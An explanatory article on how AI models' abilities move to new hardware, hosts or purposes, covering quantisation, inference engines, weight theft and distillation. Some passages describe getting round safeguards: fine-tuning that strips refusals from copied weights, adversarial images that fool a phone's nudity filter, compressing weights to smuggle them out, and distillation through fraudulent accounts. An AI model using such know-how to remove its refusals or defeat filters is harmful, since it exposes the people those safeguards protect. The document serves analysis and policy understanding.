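# Capability portability in AI systems: how easily a model's abilities can be moved to a new platform or purpose

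## What does it mean for an AI system's abilities to be portable?

Capability portability is how well an AI system's abilities survive a move to a new platform or purpose, considered together with the resources the move requires. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently it performs them, under specific conditions. By this definition, a program that reliably fixes software bugs in its developer's data centre, with its developer's tools, has shown that ability in that setting. Someone would have to test it to know whether it would do as well on a laptop, with another company's tools, or on legal contracts.

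Portability has both benefits and risks. A hospital that may not send patient records off its premises needs a model it can run in the building, and speakers of a language that large developers neglect need a model that somebody can adapt. But some people worry that once a model runs outside its developer's servers, the developer can no longer monitor it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) describes both the benefits and the risks. It is joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

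### Models, weights and harnesses

A model is the program at the core of an AI system. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers (often billions of them) that training gradually adjusts to improve the model's outputs. Inference means running the trained model on an input to produce an output, without changing the weights. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, commonly to suit it to one task. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a more powerful "teacher" model, which can work even if the student's builder has no access to the teacher's weights.

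An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, and users reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. Because a model cannot run from its weights alone, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a stricter definition of open-weight, under which the release must also include the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model reads), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Most such releases are still not fully open source, because they leave out the training data and the training code. Tse and colleagues stress that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

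A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To open files, run programs or keep a record of its earlier work, it needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies instructions, tools, memory and checks. The model and harness together form an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) writes this as "agent = model + harness" and counts two coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, as harnesses.

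### A definition in two quantities

The phrase "capability portability" has no standard definition, and writers on AI use "portability" for several other things. The engineers who took part in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) understood a model's portability in terms of the hardware and software environment it needs. *MOOSEnger* (2026), which describes an AI agent for engineering simulations, uses "model portability" to mean the ability to swap one model for another without changing the surrounding software. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, call behaviour portable when it depends only on what is at stake in a decision, not on how the decision is described.

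Software engineering offers a better starting point. Mooney, in *Developing Portable Software*, treats portability as a matter of degree: a piece of software is portable to the extent that moving and adapting it costs less than developing it again. Lenhard and Wirtz, in *Measuring the Portability of Executable Service-Oriented Processes*, write this as a formula:

degree of portability = 1 − (cost of porting ÷ cost of rewriting)

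A value of 1 means that porting the program costs nothing, and a value of 0 means that porting costs as much as rewriting it. Mooney advises against porting when the value is below 0. The value is meaningful only for a specific destination, since the same program may be easy to move between two similar computers but very hard to move to a phone.

For ordinary programs cost is nearly enough, because engineers keep repairing a ported program until it does its job. An AI system can arrive in working order and simply be worse at the job than it was. So a measure of portability for AI needs a second quantity, which is how much of the ability arrived. Call it the retained gain:

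retained gain = (recipient's score after the move − recipient's score before it) ÷ (original's score − recipient's score before the move)

Suppose a recipient scores 40 on a test before the move and 70 after it, while the original scores 80. The recipient has gained 30 of the 40 points by which it trailed the original, so the retained gain is 75%. Dividing 70 by 80 would give 87.5%, which overstates the effect of the move because it includes the 40 points the recipient already had.

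Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, use a ratio of this kind when they teach one student model the skills of several specialists. Their student and specialists start from the same model, so a specialist's improvement over the starting point is also its lead over the student. They warn that the ratio is sensitive to the size of that lead. If the recipient had started at 78 instead of 40, a single lucky point would have counted as half the ability. Retained gain is therefore most informative when the original was well ahead, and it should be reported alongside the raw scores. It is also an average, so a recipient with 75% of the gain may have learned to solve the easy three quarters of the problems and none of the hard ones, which matter most for some purposes, such as safety-critical code.

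The other quantity is the cost of the move as a share of the cost of building the ability from scratch. If the move in the example cost $500,000, and building a new system with the same score would cost $10 million, the share is 5%. The new system should be one that scores 70, as the recipient did, because using one that scores 80 would make the move look cheaper than it was. Both costs include computing, data, licences and people's time. The cost of people's time varies a great deal, and Lenhard and Wirtz note that the expense of porting depends on the skill of whoever does it. They leave skill out of their formula, but say that a precise forecast for a particular team would need an extra factor for it.

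Measuring portability requires both the share of the gain kept and the cost. Keeping 75% of the gain at 5% of the cost and keeping 98% at 60% can both count as successes, and which is more useful depends on who is moving the ability and why.

### Where an ability resides

Take a coding assistant that repairs a bank's payment software. Its general knowledge of programming is in the weights. Much of the rest of what it can do comes from the harness, which Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide into eight components:

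- planning, which breaks a task into steps and decides when to stop
- context and memory, the information the model receives and the notes it keeps between steps
- tool interfaces, which turn the model's text into actions such as opening a file
- standing instructions about how to work
- sandboxing, the hard limits on which files, networks and programs the agent can touch
- permissions, which settle what it may do without asking
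- verification, the tests and logs that catch bad work
- the runtime, which handles retries, time limits and saved progress

The tool interfaces connect the model to its tools and data, which here are the bank's code, test suite and records of past faults. All of this runs on hardware with enough memory to hold the model and enough speed to make it useful. The person who operates the system knows how to describe a fault and when to distrust a repair.

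An ability can be lost if any part it needs stays behind, however good the other parts are. Mooney gives the example of a music program on a computer with no sound hardware, which no porting strategy can make work. In practice, much depends on how hard the missing part is to replace. Anyone can install another test runner, but the bank's fault records exist only at the bank. Developers can also arrange for a needed part to exist only in an approved setting, which is the idea behind binding.

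Models and harnesses can also become adapted to each other. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), developers reportedly train some models with particular harnesses in mind, while harness code changes much faster than the models do. A harness update can change which tools the model has, how much of the conversation it sees and when it stops working, without changing the weights. Gertler and colleagues therefore argue that a test score applies to a particular combination of model and harness. Somebody who copies only the weights may get noticeably worse performance than the published score suggests.

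Using a downloaded model takes hardware and skill, which are easy to overlook because the download looks free. Tse and colleagues point out that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and technical expertise, so they expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Most people who download the weights from a public website will not be able to put the model's abilities to use.

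### Four ways to move an ability

Suppose now that the bank's assistant has become very good, and people inside and outside the bank want what it can do.

One way to move a model's abilities is to run the same model elsewhere. An engineer copies the weights to a second data centre, or compresses them to fit on a laptop, and rebuilds the harness, the software around the model. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, but a closed model requires the developer's cooperation or theft of the weights. The new machine usually had no comparable ability beforehand, so its starting score is about zero, and retained gain is roughly the score on the new machine divided by the score on the old one. Identical weights should behave nearly identically, so most of any loss will come from something outside the weights.

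A rival with no access to the weights could copy the assistant's behaviour by distillation, which means collecting many of the assistant's repairs and explanations and training its own model on them. The rival's model may have a different size and design. It could probably already program fairly well before this training, so subtracting the recipient's earlier score matters most in this case.

Developers can also move a single component. The bank might keep the harness, with its instructions and checks, and put a cheaper model inside it, which is the swap *MOOSEnger* describes. Or a researcher might isolate the change that fine-tuning made to the model's weights to teach it the bank's programming language, and try to add that change to another model. Moving a component is attractive because it is small, but a component developed in one system may rely on things that the next one lacks.

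Finally, somebody could apply the same model to a new purpose. For example, the assistant that repairs payment software could start reviewing contracts or searching other companies' software for security holes. The model can stay where it is, but the job changes, and often so do the data, the users and the harm a mistake can do. Retained gain is hardest to apply to this kind of move, because tests of bug fixing and contract review share no scale. A comparison needs a substitute for the original, such as a system built for contract review from the start.

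Real cases often combine these. A group might download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on another system's outputs and then use it for work that neither developer had planned.

### Generalisation, robustness and willingness

Portability overlaps with three other properties, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about what a move has done.

Generalisation is performance on data that the model did not see in training. Dong and colleagues describe the usual test, in which a researcher fixes the kinds of input and answer in advance and checks whether performance holds on fresh examples. Portability is a different property, because a model that passes this test can still be hard to move, for instance if it needs a rare chip, and a model that fails can be easy to move, though the copy will fail on the same examples as the original. Generalisation and portability are most closely related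 when someone gives a model a new purpose, since the new work usually brings unfamiliar data.

Robustness is how well a system performs in the same setting when its inputs are disturbed, for example by misspelt requests, odd phrasing or a deliberate attack. Behavioural portability, as Dong and colleagues use the term, is closer to robustness than to moving a model, and they describe it as a structured form of robustness.

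The hardest part of judging a model's abilities is telling unwillingness from inability. Developers train many models to refuse certain requests, and tests score a refusal the same as a failure. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it, and write that standard training on example refusals or human preferences mostly suppresses capabilities. They add that even "unlearning", training meant to delete a piece of knowledge, can leave traces from which the knowledge later returns. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes latent capabilities, which the right prompt or an adjustment to the model's internal signals can bring out, from absent ones, which require training.

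If the bank's assistant declines to write malicious software, and a copy of it complies after a little fine-tuning on somebody else's computer, the copy need not have learned anything about malicious software. The fine-tuning may have removed only the refusal, leaving an ability that was already in the weights. Tse and colleagues note that even fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken refusals. Conversely, a tester who sees a moved model score zero may conclude that it has lost the ability, when it is only refusing. The amount of training needed to restore the ability gives a rough way to tell. If a little fine-tuning restores something that would take long and expensive training to build from nothing, the model most likely had the ability all along.

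## What does it take to run the same model somewhere else?

Developers usually compile an ordinary program before shipping it, which turns it into instructions for one family of processors. Moving it to another family means compiling it again and often rewriting parts of it. Neural networks, the kind of model behind almost all current AI, are easier to move. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) explains that a neural network is usually stored in a file containing its weights and a description of the mathematical operations to perform with them. The file contains no processor instructions. A separate program, the inference engine, reads the file and carries out the operations on the chip.

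One engine can run many models because developers build models from a limited set of standard operations, such as matrix multiplication. A model that translates French and a model that writes code may use the same operations and differ only in their weights. Making each operation fast on each chip takes a lot of work, so most developers use one of a few existing engines, most of which are open source. Someone who obtains a model file can usually download an engine that runs it.

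Guyomard and colleagues tried this with SafetyCore, a service Google introduced on Android phones in November 2024. It detects nudity in images, and Google's messaging app uses it to blur those images and show a warning. The model runs on the phone so that private pictures don't have to go to a server. The researchers copied the model from a phone, converted it to a different engine's format, and saw no significant difference between the converted model and the original. They then used their copy to find small changes to images that made the phone's filter misclassify them.

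SafetyCore's model is an image classifier small enough for a phone, and everyone who has the service already has the file. A large language model is the same kind of file, but its size makes it much harder to run.

### Download time and memory

An open-weight model with one trillion weights (also called parameters) takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight. That is 16 trillion bits, so downloading it at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 4 bits per weight, the file is 0.5 terabytes and the download takes about 1.1 hours.

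Running the model takes more than a fast connection. To answer at a useful speed, the weights have to be in the memory of accelerators, which are chips designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a page of performance results, lists the company's B200 accelerator with 180 gigabytes of memory and its GB300 with 288. Dividing the file size by these figures gives the smallest number of chips that can hold the model:

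| Bits per weight | File size | Download at 1 gigabit per second | B200 chips | GB300 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 12 | 7 |
| 8 | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours | 3 | 2 |

Real systems need more memory than this, because the chips must also hold working data for every conversation in progress, which grows with the length of the text. Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a few parts of the network process each token (a word or piece of a word). This saves computation but not much memory, since the next token may need different parts.

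Whether a model fits on a given machine can depend on how many bits each weight takes up. The 8-bit version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, takes about 280 gigabytes, according to Alauda's deployment guide *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)*. That is too much for a server with eight 32-gigabyte Huawei chips, which have 256 gigabytes in total. The version with 4-bit weights takes about 151 gigabytes and fits on that server, though it uses all eight chips, according to Alauda's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W4A8)*.

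### Quantisation

Storing each weight in fewer bits is called quantisation. In the simplest method, which Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, describe, an engineer takes a small group of weights and divides the range between the lowest and the highest into equal steps. With b bits per weight, the size of a step is

step = (highest weight − lowest weight) ÷ (2^b − 1)

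The file then records only the number of the nearest level for each weight. It stores the step and the lowest value once for the whole group. Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.8 to 0.7. Four bits allow 16 levels, which are 0.1 apart. A weight of 0.234 is closest to 0.2, so the engine uses 0.2, an error of 0.034. With 8 bits, the levels are only about 0.006 apart, and the largest error is about 0.003. More careful methods run sample text through the model and adjust the weights to offset some of the rounding error.

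These errors matter little for large models. Kurtić and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations on three sizes of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. On one set of academic tests, the 8-bit versions kept 99.75% of the original score on average and the 4-bit versions kept 99.36%. On a harder set, the 4-bit versions kept 96.1% for the model with 8 billion weights and 98.9% for the one with 405 billion. The harder set comes closer to measuring retained gain because its scoring subtracts the points a model would get by guessing.

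Very small models lose much more. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), going from 8 bits to 4 lowered the score of a 32-billion-weight model from 73.08% to 72.67%, and that of a half-billion-weight model from 21.31% to 12.77%.

Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, are more sensitive to quantisation. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compared several quantisation methods on such models, using six tests of mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning. Qwen3-30B, with 30 billion weights, averaged 74.8% at 16 bits, between 74.1% and 77.3% at 4 bits, depending on the method, and between 64.4% and 74.7% at 3 bits. The smaller Qwen3-4B averaged 72.5% at 16 bits and as little as 45.7% at 3 bits. One 3-bit method cut its score on competition mathematics from 76.7% to 20%. None of the tests had more than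 100 questions, so chance could explain a difference of a point or two, but not the large drops.

Lian and colleagues also found that quantised models often write more before they answer. Under two of the 3-bit methods, Qwen3-4B wrote almost four times as much reasoning as the original. 4-bit weights normally let a model produce tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, but the 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds to finish a test that the 16-bit version finished in 285. Compressing a model may therefore save less money than expected, even if the answers are just as good. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no accuracy drop larger than 3.1 points across five models, but warns that accuracy alone makes quantisation look safer than it is.

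### Same weights, different results

A model that fits in memory can still work badly if the software around it is wrong. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes one such case. vLLM is a popular open-source inference engine, and the model was Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The test measured tool calls, which a model writes in a fixed format to request an action from the harness, such as running a search. Over about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls. The first attempt on vLLM produced 218, or 17% as many.

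Most of the failures came from how vLLM prepared the text. Before a chat model can answer, software has to put the conversation in the format used in its training, including a marker that opens the model's turn. vLLM left this marker out, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. vLLM also garbled some empty messages and discarded valid tool calls whose labels were slightly unusual. The fixes required help from Moonshot's engineers and raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000, or 78% of the original. Part of the remaining gap arose because Moonshot's service had a component that stops the model from calling tools the user has not offered, and vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

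Similar problems affect the companies, or hosts, that run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access to them. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the same competition mathematics problems to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on different hosts. Six hosts scored 93.3%, Amazon 83.3% and Microsoft's Azure 80%. The lowest score, 36.7%, came from a host that sells heavily compressed models. Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. Within days, Microsoft updated the software and Azure's score rose to 93.3%.

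Moonshot AI found that such differences were widespread among hosts of its models. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many early complaints to hosts and users choosing the wrong settings for how randomly the model picks its words. The company now publishes a set of tests for hosts that takes about 15 hours to run on two eight-chip servers.

A host may also run something other than the exact model it advertises. *DiFR* (2025) describes an audit that used 2,000 prompts to compare public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with a reference copy. Groq's outputs matched the reference closely, while those of Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Divergence is a sign of different software or settings, but does not by itself mean the answers are worse.

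Hosts also differ in ways that accuracy tests don't measure. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied hosted open-weight models in late 2025 and found that prices were mostly close to the developer's own, but speed, reliability and maximum input length varied widely. If a host accepts less text than a task requires, the model cannot do that task there. The data came from a service that directs customers' requests to different hosts, and several of the researchers work for the company that owns it, so they have an interest in finding such differences.

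The Kimi K2 and Azure failures were fixable because they were in software that anyone could inspect or replace. A rival that copied the bank's coding assistant would find it harder to replace the bank's private fault records or experienced staff.

### Changing the chip

A model file can run on a new type of chip once someone writes an engine for that chip, but it may run very slowly at first. Speed depends on kernels, which are small programs that each perform one operation, or a few together, as fast as a particular chip allows. If a chip has no kernel for some operation, the engine uses slower general-purpose code.

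Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tracked this process for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion weights that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in April 2026. On the day of release, the model ran on AMD's MI355X chip but produced only one or two tokens per second for each user, slower than most people read. Within about a month, AMD's engineers made it more than 100 times as fast on the same chip. Almost all the improvement came from replacing general-purpose code with specialized kernels, including ones that let the chip use the model's 4-bit weights.

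Shan and colleagues also found a worse problem on Nvidia's chips, which run most open-weight models well. One of Nvidia's own engines was built for a model dimension of 4,096, but in V4 Pro that dimension is 7,168. A check in the code caught the mismatch and stopped the program, but Nvidia's engineers removed the check instead of fixing the cause. For more than a week, the engine produced garbage with its default settings, while other engines ran the same model correctly on Nvidia's chips.

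DeepSeek has gone furthest in moving its models to another maker's chips. US export controls limit which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy, so DeepSeek has worked with Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative. Shan and colleagues report that DeepSeek designed V4 partly for Ascend, which makes it easier to move than a model designed only for Nvidia chips. DeepSeek released programming tools and libraries for Ascend in September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *China's DeepSeek Teams Up With Huawei To Advance Ascend Chip Infra*. In December, it published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model to customers on these chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

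DeepSeek also released performance figures from a busy afternoon, which HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* compares with those for an unnamed rival chip, widely believed to be Nvidia's B200 or GB200. The typical wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds on Ascend and 205 on the rival, a difference users would barely notice. Each user then received about 138 tokens per second on Ascend and 239 on the rival. At its off-peak prices, DeepSeek earned about 118 yuan an hour from each Ascend chip and 318 from each rival chip, so it needs about 2.7 Ascend chips to match the revenue from one rival chip. Whether that makes Ascend more expensive to use depends on the price of the chips and the electricity they consume.

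Much of Ascend's performance came from software. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that output per chip rose from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second after DeepSeek improved its code and spread the model across 64 chips instead of 32. Generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. Ascend reads memory half as fast as a GB200, but has only 17% of the GB200's peak computing power. It is about three times slower at reading a long prompt, which depends more on computing power.

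Another company could not get the same results just by downloading DeepSeek's code. ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* reports that the release omits the software for load balancing and for reusing earlier computation, because both are closely tied to DeepSeek's internal systems. DeepSeek says the smallest efficient setup is 128 chips. Small teams can run the model on far fewer, but each answer will cost them more.

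### Why developers guard the weights

The US research organisation RAND (2024) argues that a model's weights are the most important thing for its developer to protect, because they combine the results of the computing power, data and improved algorithms that make training expensive. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Somebody who stole the weights would avoid those costs. They would need only the model's architecture, which they might be able to work out from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

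The experience with Kimi K2 and AMD's chips suggests that this list should also include good serving software. A thief could not ask the developer's engineers for help. But AMD's engineers solved most of their problems in a month, and a thief using ordinary Nvidia chips could start from open-source engines that already work well. Running a stolen model is still far easier than training a comparable one.

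RAND also considers weights easier to protect than the architecture or the training data. A description of the architecture is short enough for an engineer to remember, and many employees need to know it. Much of the training data comes from public sources. The weights take up terabytes, and most employees can do their work without being able to copy them. A transfer of that size is also easier to notice, but this advantage may be shrinking. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that thieves could compress weights far more than operators normally do, and so smuggle them out much faster. These protections don't apply to open-weight models because, as RAND points out, there is no value in guarding one copy of a file that anybody can download.

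## How much of a model's ability can be copied from its outputs?

A developer can keep a model's weights secret while selling access to its answers. Anyone who collects enough of those answers can use them to train another model, a process called distillation. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. In 2026, distillation also became the subject of an international dispute when Anthropic and the US government accused Chinese companies of secretly distilling American models.

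A stolen copy of a model's weights has all the abilities those weights contain, while a distilled student is a new model that may match its teacher at some tasks and fall well short at others.

### Three forms of distillation

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software running it picks one. Forms of distillation differ in which model writes the text and in whether the student learns from only the chosen tokens or also from the probabilities.

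Training on the teacher's text requires the least access. Someone sends the teacher a large number of prompts, saves the answers, and trains the student to write the same answers. The training tries to reduce the cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability that the student gives to the first token of the teacher's answer, p₂ is the probability it gives to the second token after seeing the first, and so on. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the total, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most where it would have written something different from the teacher. This method works with any teacher model that answers questions, even through a chat window.

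Matching the teacher's probabilities gives the student more to learn from. If the teacher writes "large", the text does not show that "big" was almost as likely, but the probabilities do. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which at each step adds up the following over every token v in the vocabulary:

forward KL = Σ T(v) × log(T(v) ÷ S(v))

T(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, and S(v) is the student's. The sum is zero only when the two models assign the same probability to every token. Calculating it requires the teacher's probabilities, which in practice means having the teacher's weights or using an API that returns the probabilities.

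Both methods usually train the student on text it did not write. When the student later works alone, an early mistake can lead it into a situation that none of its examples covered. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answers. The teacher then supplies its own probabilities for each step of the student's attempt. Training usually reduces the reverse KL, which swaps the two models:

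reverse KL = Σ S(v) × log(S(v) ÷ T(v))

Li, Jiang and colleagues use a version that needs only the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote. Training reinforces a token if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did. This still requires a teacher that can report probabilities for another model's text, which ordinary chat services don't offer. A customer can ask the teacher to grade the student's work in words, but that gives only one grade for a whole answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Anthropic's model, Claude, as a grader in this way.

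### Style, skills and facts

Early attempts to copy a leading model by training on its outputs had little success. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Human raters liked the fine-tuned models' answers because the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style. But on more targeted tests, the models had closed little of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered heavily. The researchers concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models than from collecting more imitation data.

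Since then, base models have improved greatly, and teachers have begun to write out long reasoning, so students see the steps as well as the answer. Li, Jiang and colleagues trained a student with 9 billion weights only on answers that three specialist models had written in advance, one each for mathematics, coding and following instructions. Before training, each specialist led the student by 3 to 6 points in its own subject. Afterwards, the student had closed almost the whole gap in mathematics and instruction following, and it scored 3 points higher than the coding specialist. Its average score was also higher than that of any of the on-policy students of the same size, although the two kinds of training used different amounts of text and computing.

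The conditions were favourable because the specialists were the same size as the student and had started from the same model. Models with a common origin can even pass on traits that do not show in the text. The leads were also small. Still, a customer who sees only text does not seem greatly disadvantaged.

The 2023 finding has held up better for facts. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested facts separately from the skill of combining them. Their facts were tables that give a third digit for each pair of digits, filled at random so that no model could work out a missing entry. The student first learned 20 tables and how to apply them in a chain, where each step uses the result of the one before, but not five other tables or how to solve branching problems, which require working out separate parts and combining them later. Tang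 and Yang then trained one teacher on the five extra tables and another on branching problems.

On-policy distillation transferred the branching skill from teacher to student. Across four models with 0.6 to 7 billion weights, students solved an average of 79.1% of branching problems whose structure had appeared in neither the teacher's training nor their own, compared with 0.7% for students whose teacher had no extra knowledge. The new tables hardly transferred. Students correctly answered 13.1% of single questions about them and 0.5% of the longer problems that used them at every step.

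The reason is that reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so a token barely counts if the student gives it almost no probability. Suppose the right digit is 8, and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.9, while the student strongly favors a wrong answer and gives 8 only 0.001. If the two models divide the remaining probability among the other tokens in the same proportions, forward KL pushes up the student's score for 8 about 100 times as hard as reverse KL does.

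When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, accuracy on the new tables rose from 11.0% to 54.1% in one model and from 33.0% to 94.1% in another. These results were almost the same whether the teacher or the student had written the text. Student-written text helped mainly with multi-step problems. Mixing the two kinds of KL worked better still in the first model, which reached 64.3% on the new tables and 86.4% on the branching problems.

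The experiments also covered real subjects, using a model with 4 billion weights and on-policy distillation with reverse KL. One teacher scored 84.6% on 809 questions about facts from 2026, but its student fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. A mathematics teacher scored 43.8% on 201 competition problems, and its student rose from 17.4% to 23.9%, a retained gain of about 25%. Some of that rise may not have come from the teacher's mathematical ability, because the facts teacher's student also improved on the mathematics problems, to 19.4%.

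Facts can still be copied. The facts teacher learned them through ordinary fine-tuning on the 809 questions and answers, and a rival with the same text could train its own model the same way. But the rival would need text containing each fact, whereas a skill learned on some problems carries over to others. Someone with a limited number of queries will therefore usually get more from worked solutions than from trivia. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 mostly targeted reasoning, coding and tool use.

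### How much of the teacher's lead a student keeps

How well a skill transfers also depends on how the student is trained. When Li, Jiang and colleagues' mathematics specialist was the only teacher, on-policy students of three sizes kept 87% to 96% of its lead in competition mathematics. When all three specialists taught the same student, each marking the prompts in its own subject, the student kept only 14% to 32% of that lead.

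The mathematics teacher was the same in both cases. But the instruction-following specialist's feedback varied much more widely, and it drowned out the rest. In the student with 4 billion weights it accounted for 94% of the combined change to the weights at the start of training. The researchers corrected this by multiplying the feedback in each subject by

multiplier = spread of all feedback ÷ spread of feedback in that subject

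with a minimum of 0.25 and a maximum of 4. The retained gain in mathematics rose to between 61% and 90%. For the two larger students, fixed multipliers close to the measured ones worked about as well. An attempt at distillation can therefore fail because of a fault in the recipe, so one failure is weak evidence that an ability is hard to copy.

These percentages come from tests that limited each answer to about 8,000 tokens. The specialist led by 11 to 13 points under that limit, but by 2 to 5 points when the limit was doubled. Much of what the specialist taught was probably how to reach an answer in fewer tokens.

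The size of the student seems to matter too. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained four models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, each with the next larger model as its teacher. The students learned to match the teacher's full probabilities on existing worked solutions, using reverse KL, and were tested on 581 olympiad-style math problems and 164 programming tasks. Larger students gained less, and the researchers conclude that this kind of distillation helps most for students with fewer than 2 billion weights.

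But the teacher's lead also shrank. Each lead in the table is the difference between the two models' scores before distillation. The last row has no lead because the 14-billion-weight teacher was not one of the students.

| Student (weights) | Teacher (weights) | Gain in mathematics | Teacher's lead | Retained | Gain in coding | Teacher's lead | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4.30 | 15.66 | 27% | 3.66 | 24.39 | 15% |
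| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 2.58 | 11.19 | 23% | 2.44 | 15.85 | 15% |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 0.00 | 1.89 | 0% | 1.83 | 9.15 | 20% |
| 8 billion | 14 billion | −1.03 | – | – | 0.61 | – | – |

In coding, the retained gain did not shrink over the first three students. In mathematics, it fell to zero for the third, but that teacher was less than 2 points ahead, so there was little to copy. A much stronger teacher might have taught the larger students more. The two larger students were also fine-tuned with a method that updates fewer parameters. Each model was trained only once, and in coding a gain of 3.66 points is six more tasks solved and 0.61 points is one, so chance could account for much of the pattern.

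Li, Guo and colleagues offer another explanation, which may also be partly right: a student that can already follow the reasoning has less to learn from examples of it. They showed each student the first quarter, half or three quarters of a correct solution and had it finish the solution. The smallest model succeeded 71.0% of the time and the 4-billion-weight model 91.9%.

None of these students had more than 9 billion weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, more than 100 times as many, and a student of that size has far more knowledge to build on, so these experiments are a poor guide to how much it could learn from a frontier teacher.

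### Losses that a score can hide

A student with a high retained gain may still be a worse copy than it looks. Wang (2026) argues in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that researchers too often treat a matching test score as proof of a matching ability. The distilled student of the bank's coding assistant, for example, could repair as many faults as the assistant and still be worse at noticing that a fault report is too vague to act on, or at recovering after its first repair fails. The student is trained only to match what the developer chose to collect, so other abilities may or may not transfer.

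Wang draws on earlier work to list properties that ordinary scores may not capture, such as knowing when an answer is likely to be wrong, handling rare or hostile inputs, citing the right evidence and refusing the right requests. One example is a test of distilled code models that rewrites programs without changing what they do. A student can keep its usual accuracy and still react differently from its teacher to these changes. The test found differences in up to 62% of behaviour that accuracy had not revealed, and the students' performance under attack fell by up to 285% more than their teachers' did.

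Those are maximums for one kind of model, and Wang reports no new experiments. The argument is also about reliability, which matters more to some users than to others. A hospital that replaces a large model with its student should worry about all these losses, but someone who wants a teacher's hacking skill without its refusals may welcome some of them.

### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, for one of them, MiniMax, public product plans. OpenAI made a similar accusation that month, telling a US House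 committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

The reported numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million conversations with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them, totaling about 190 million exchanges. The September count for Alibaba covers some of the same weeks as the June count, so the two should not be added together.

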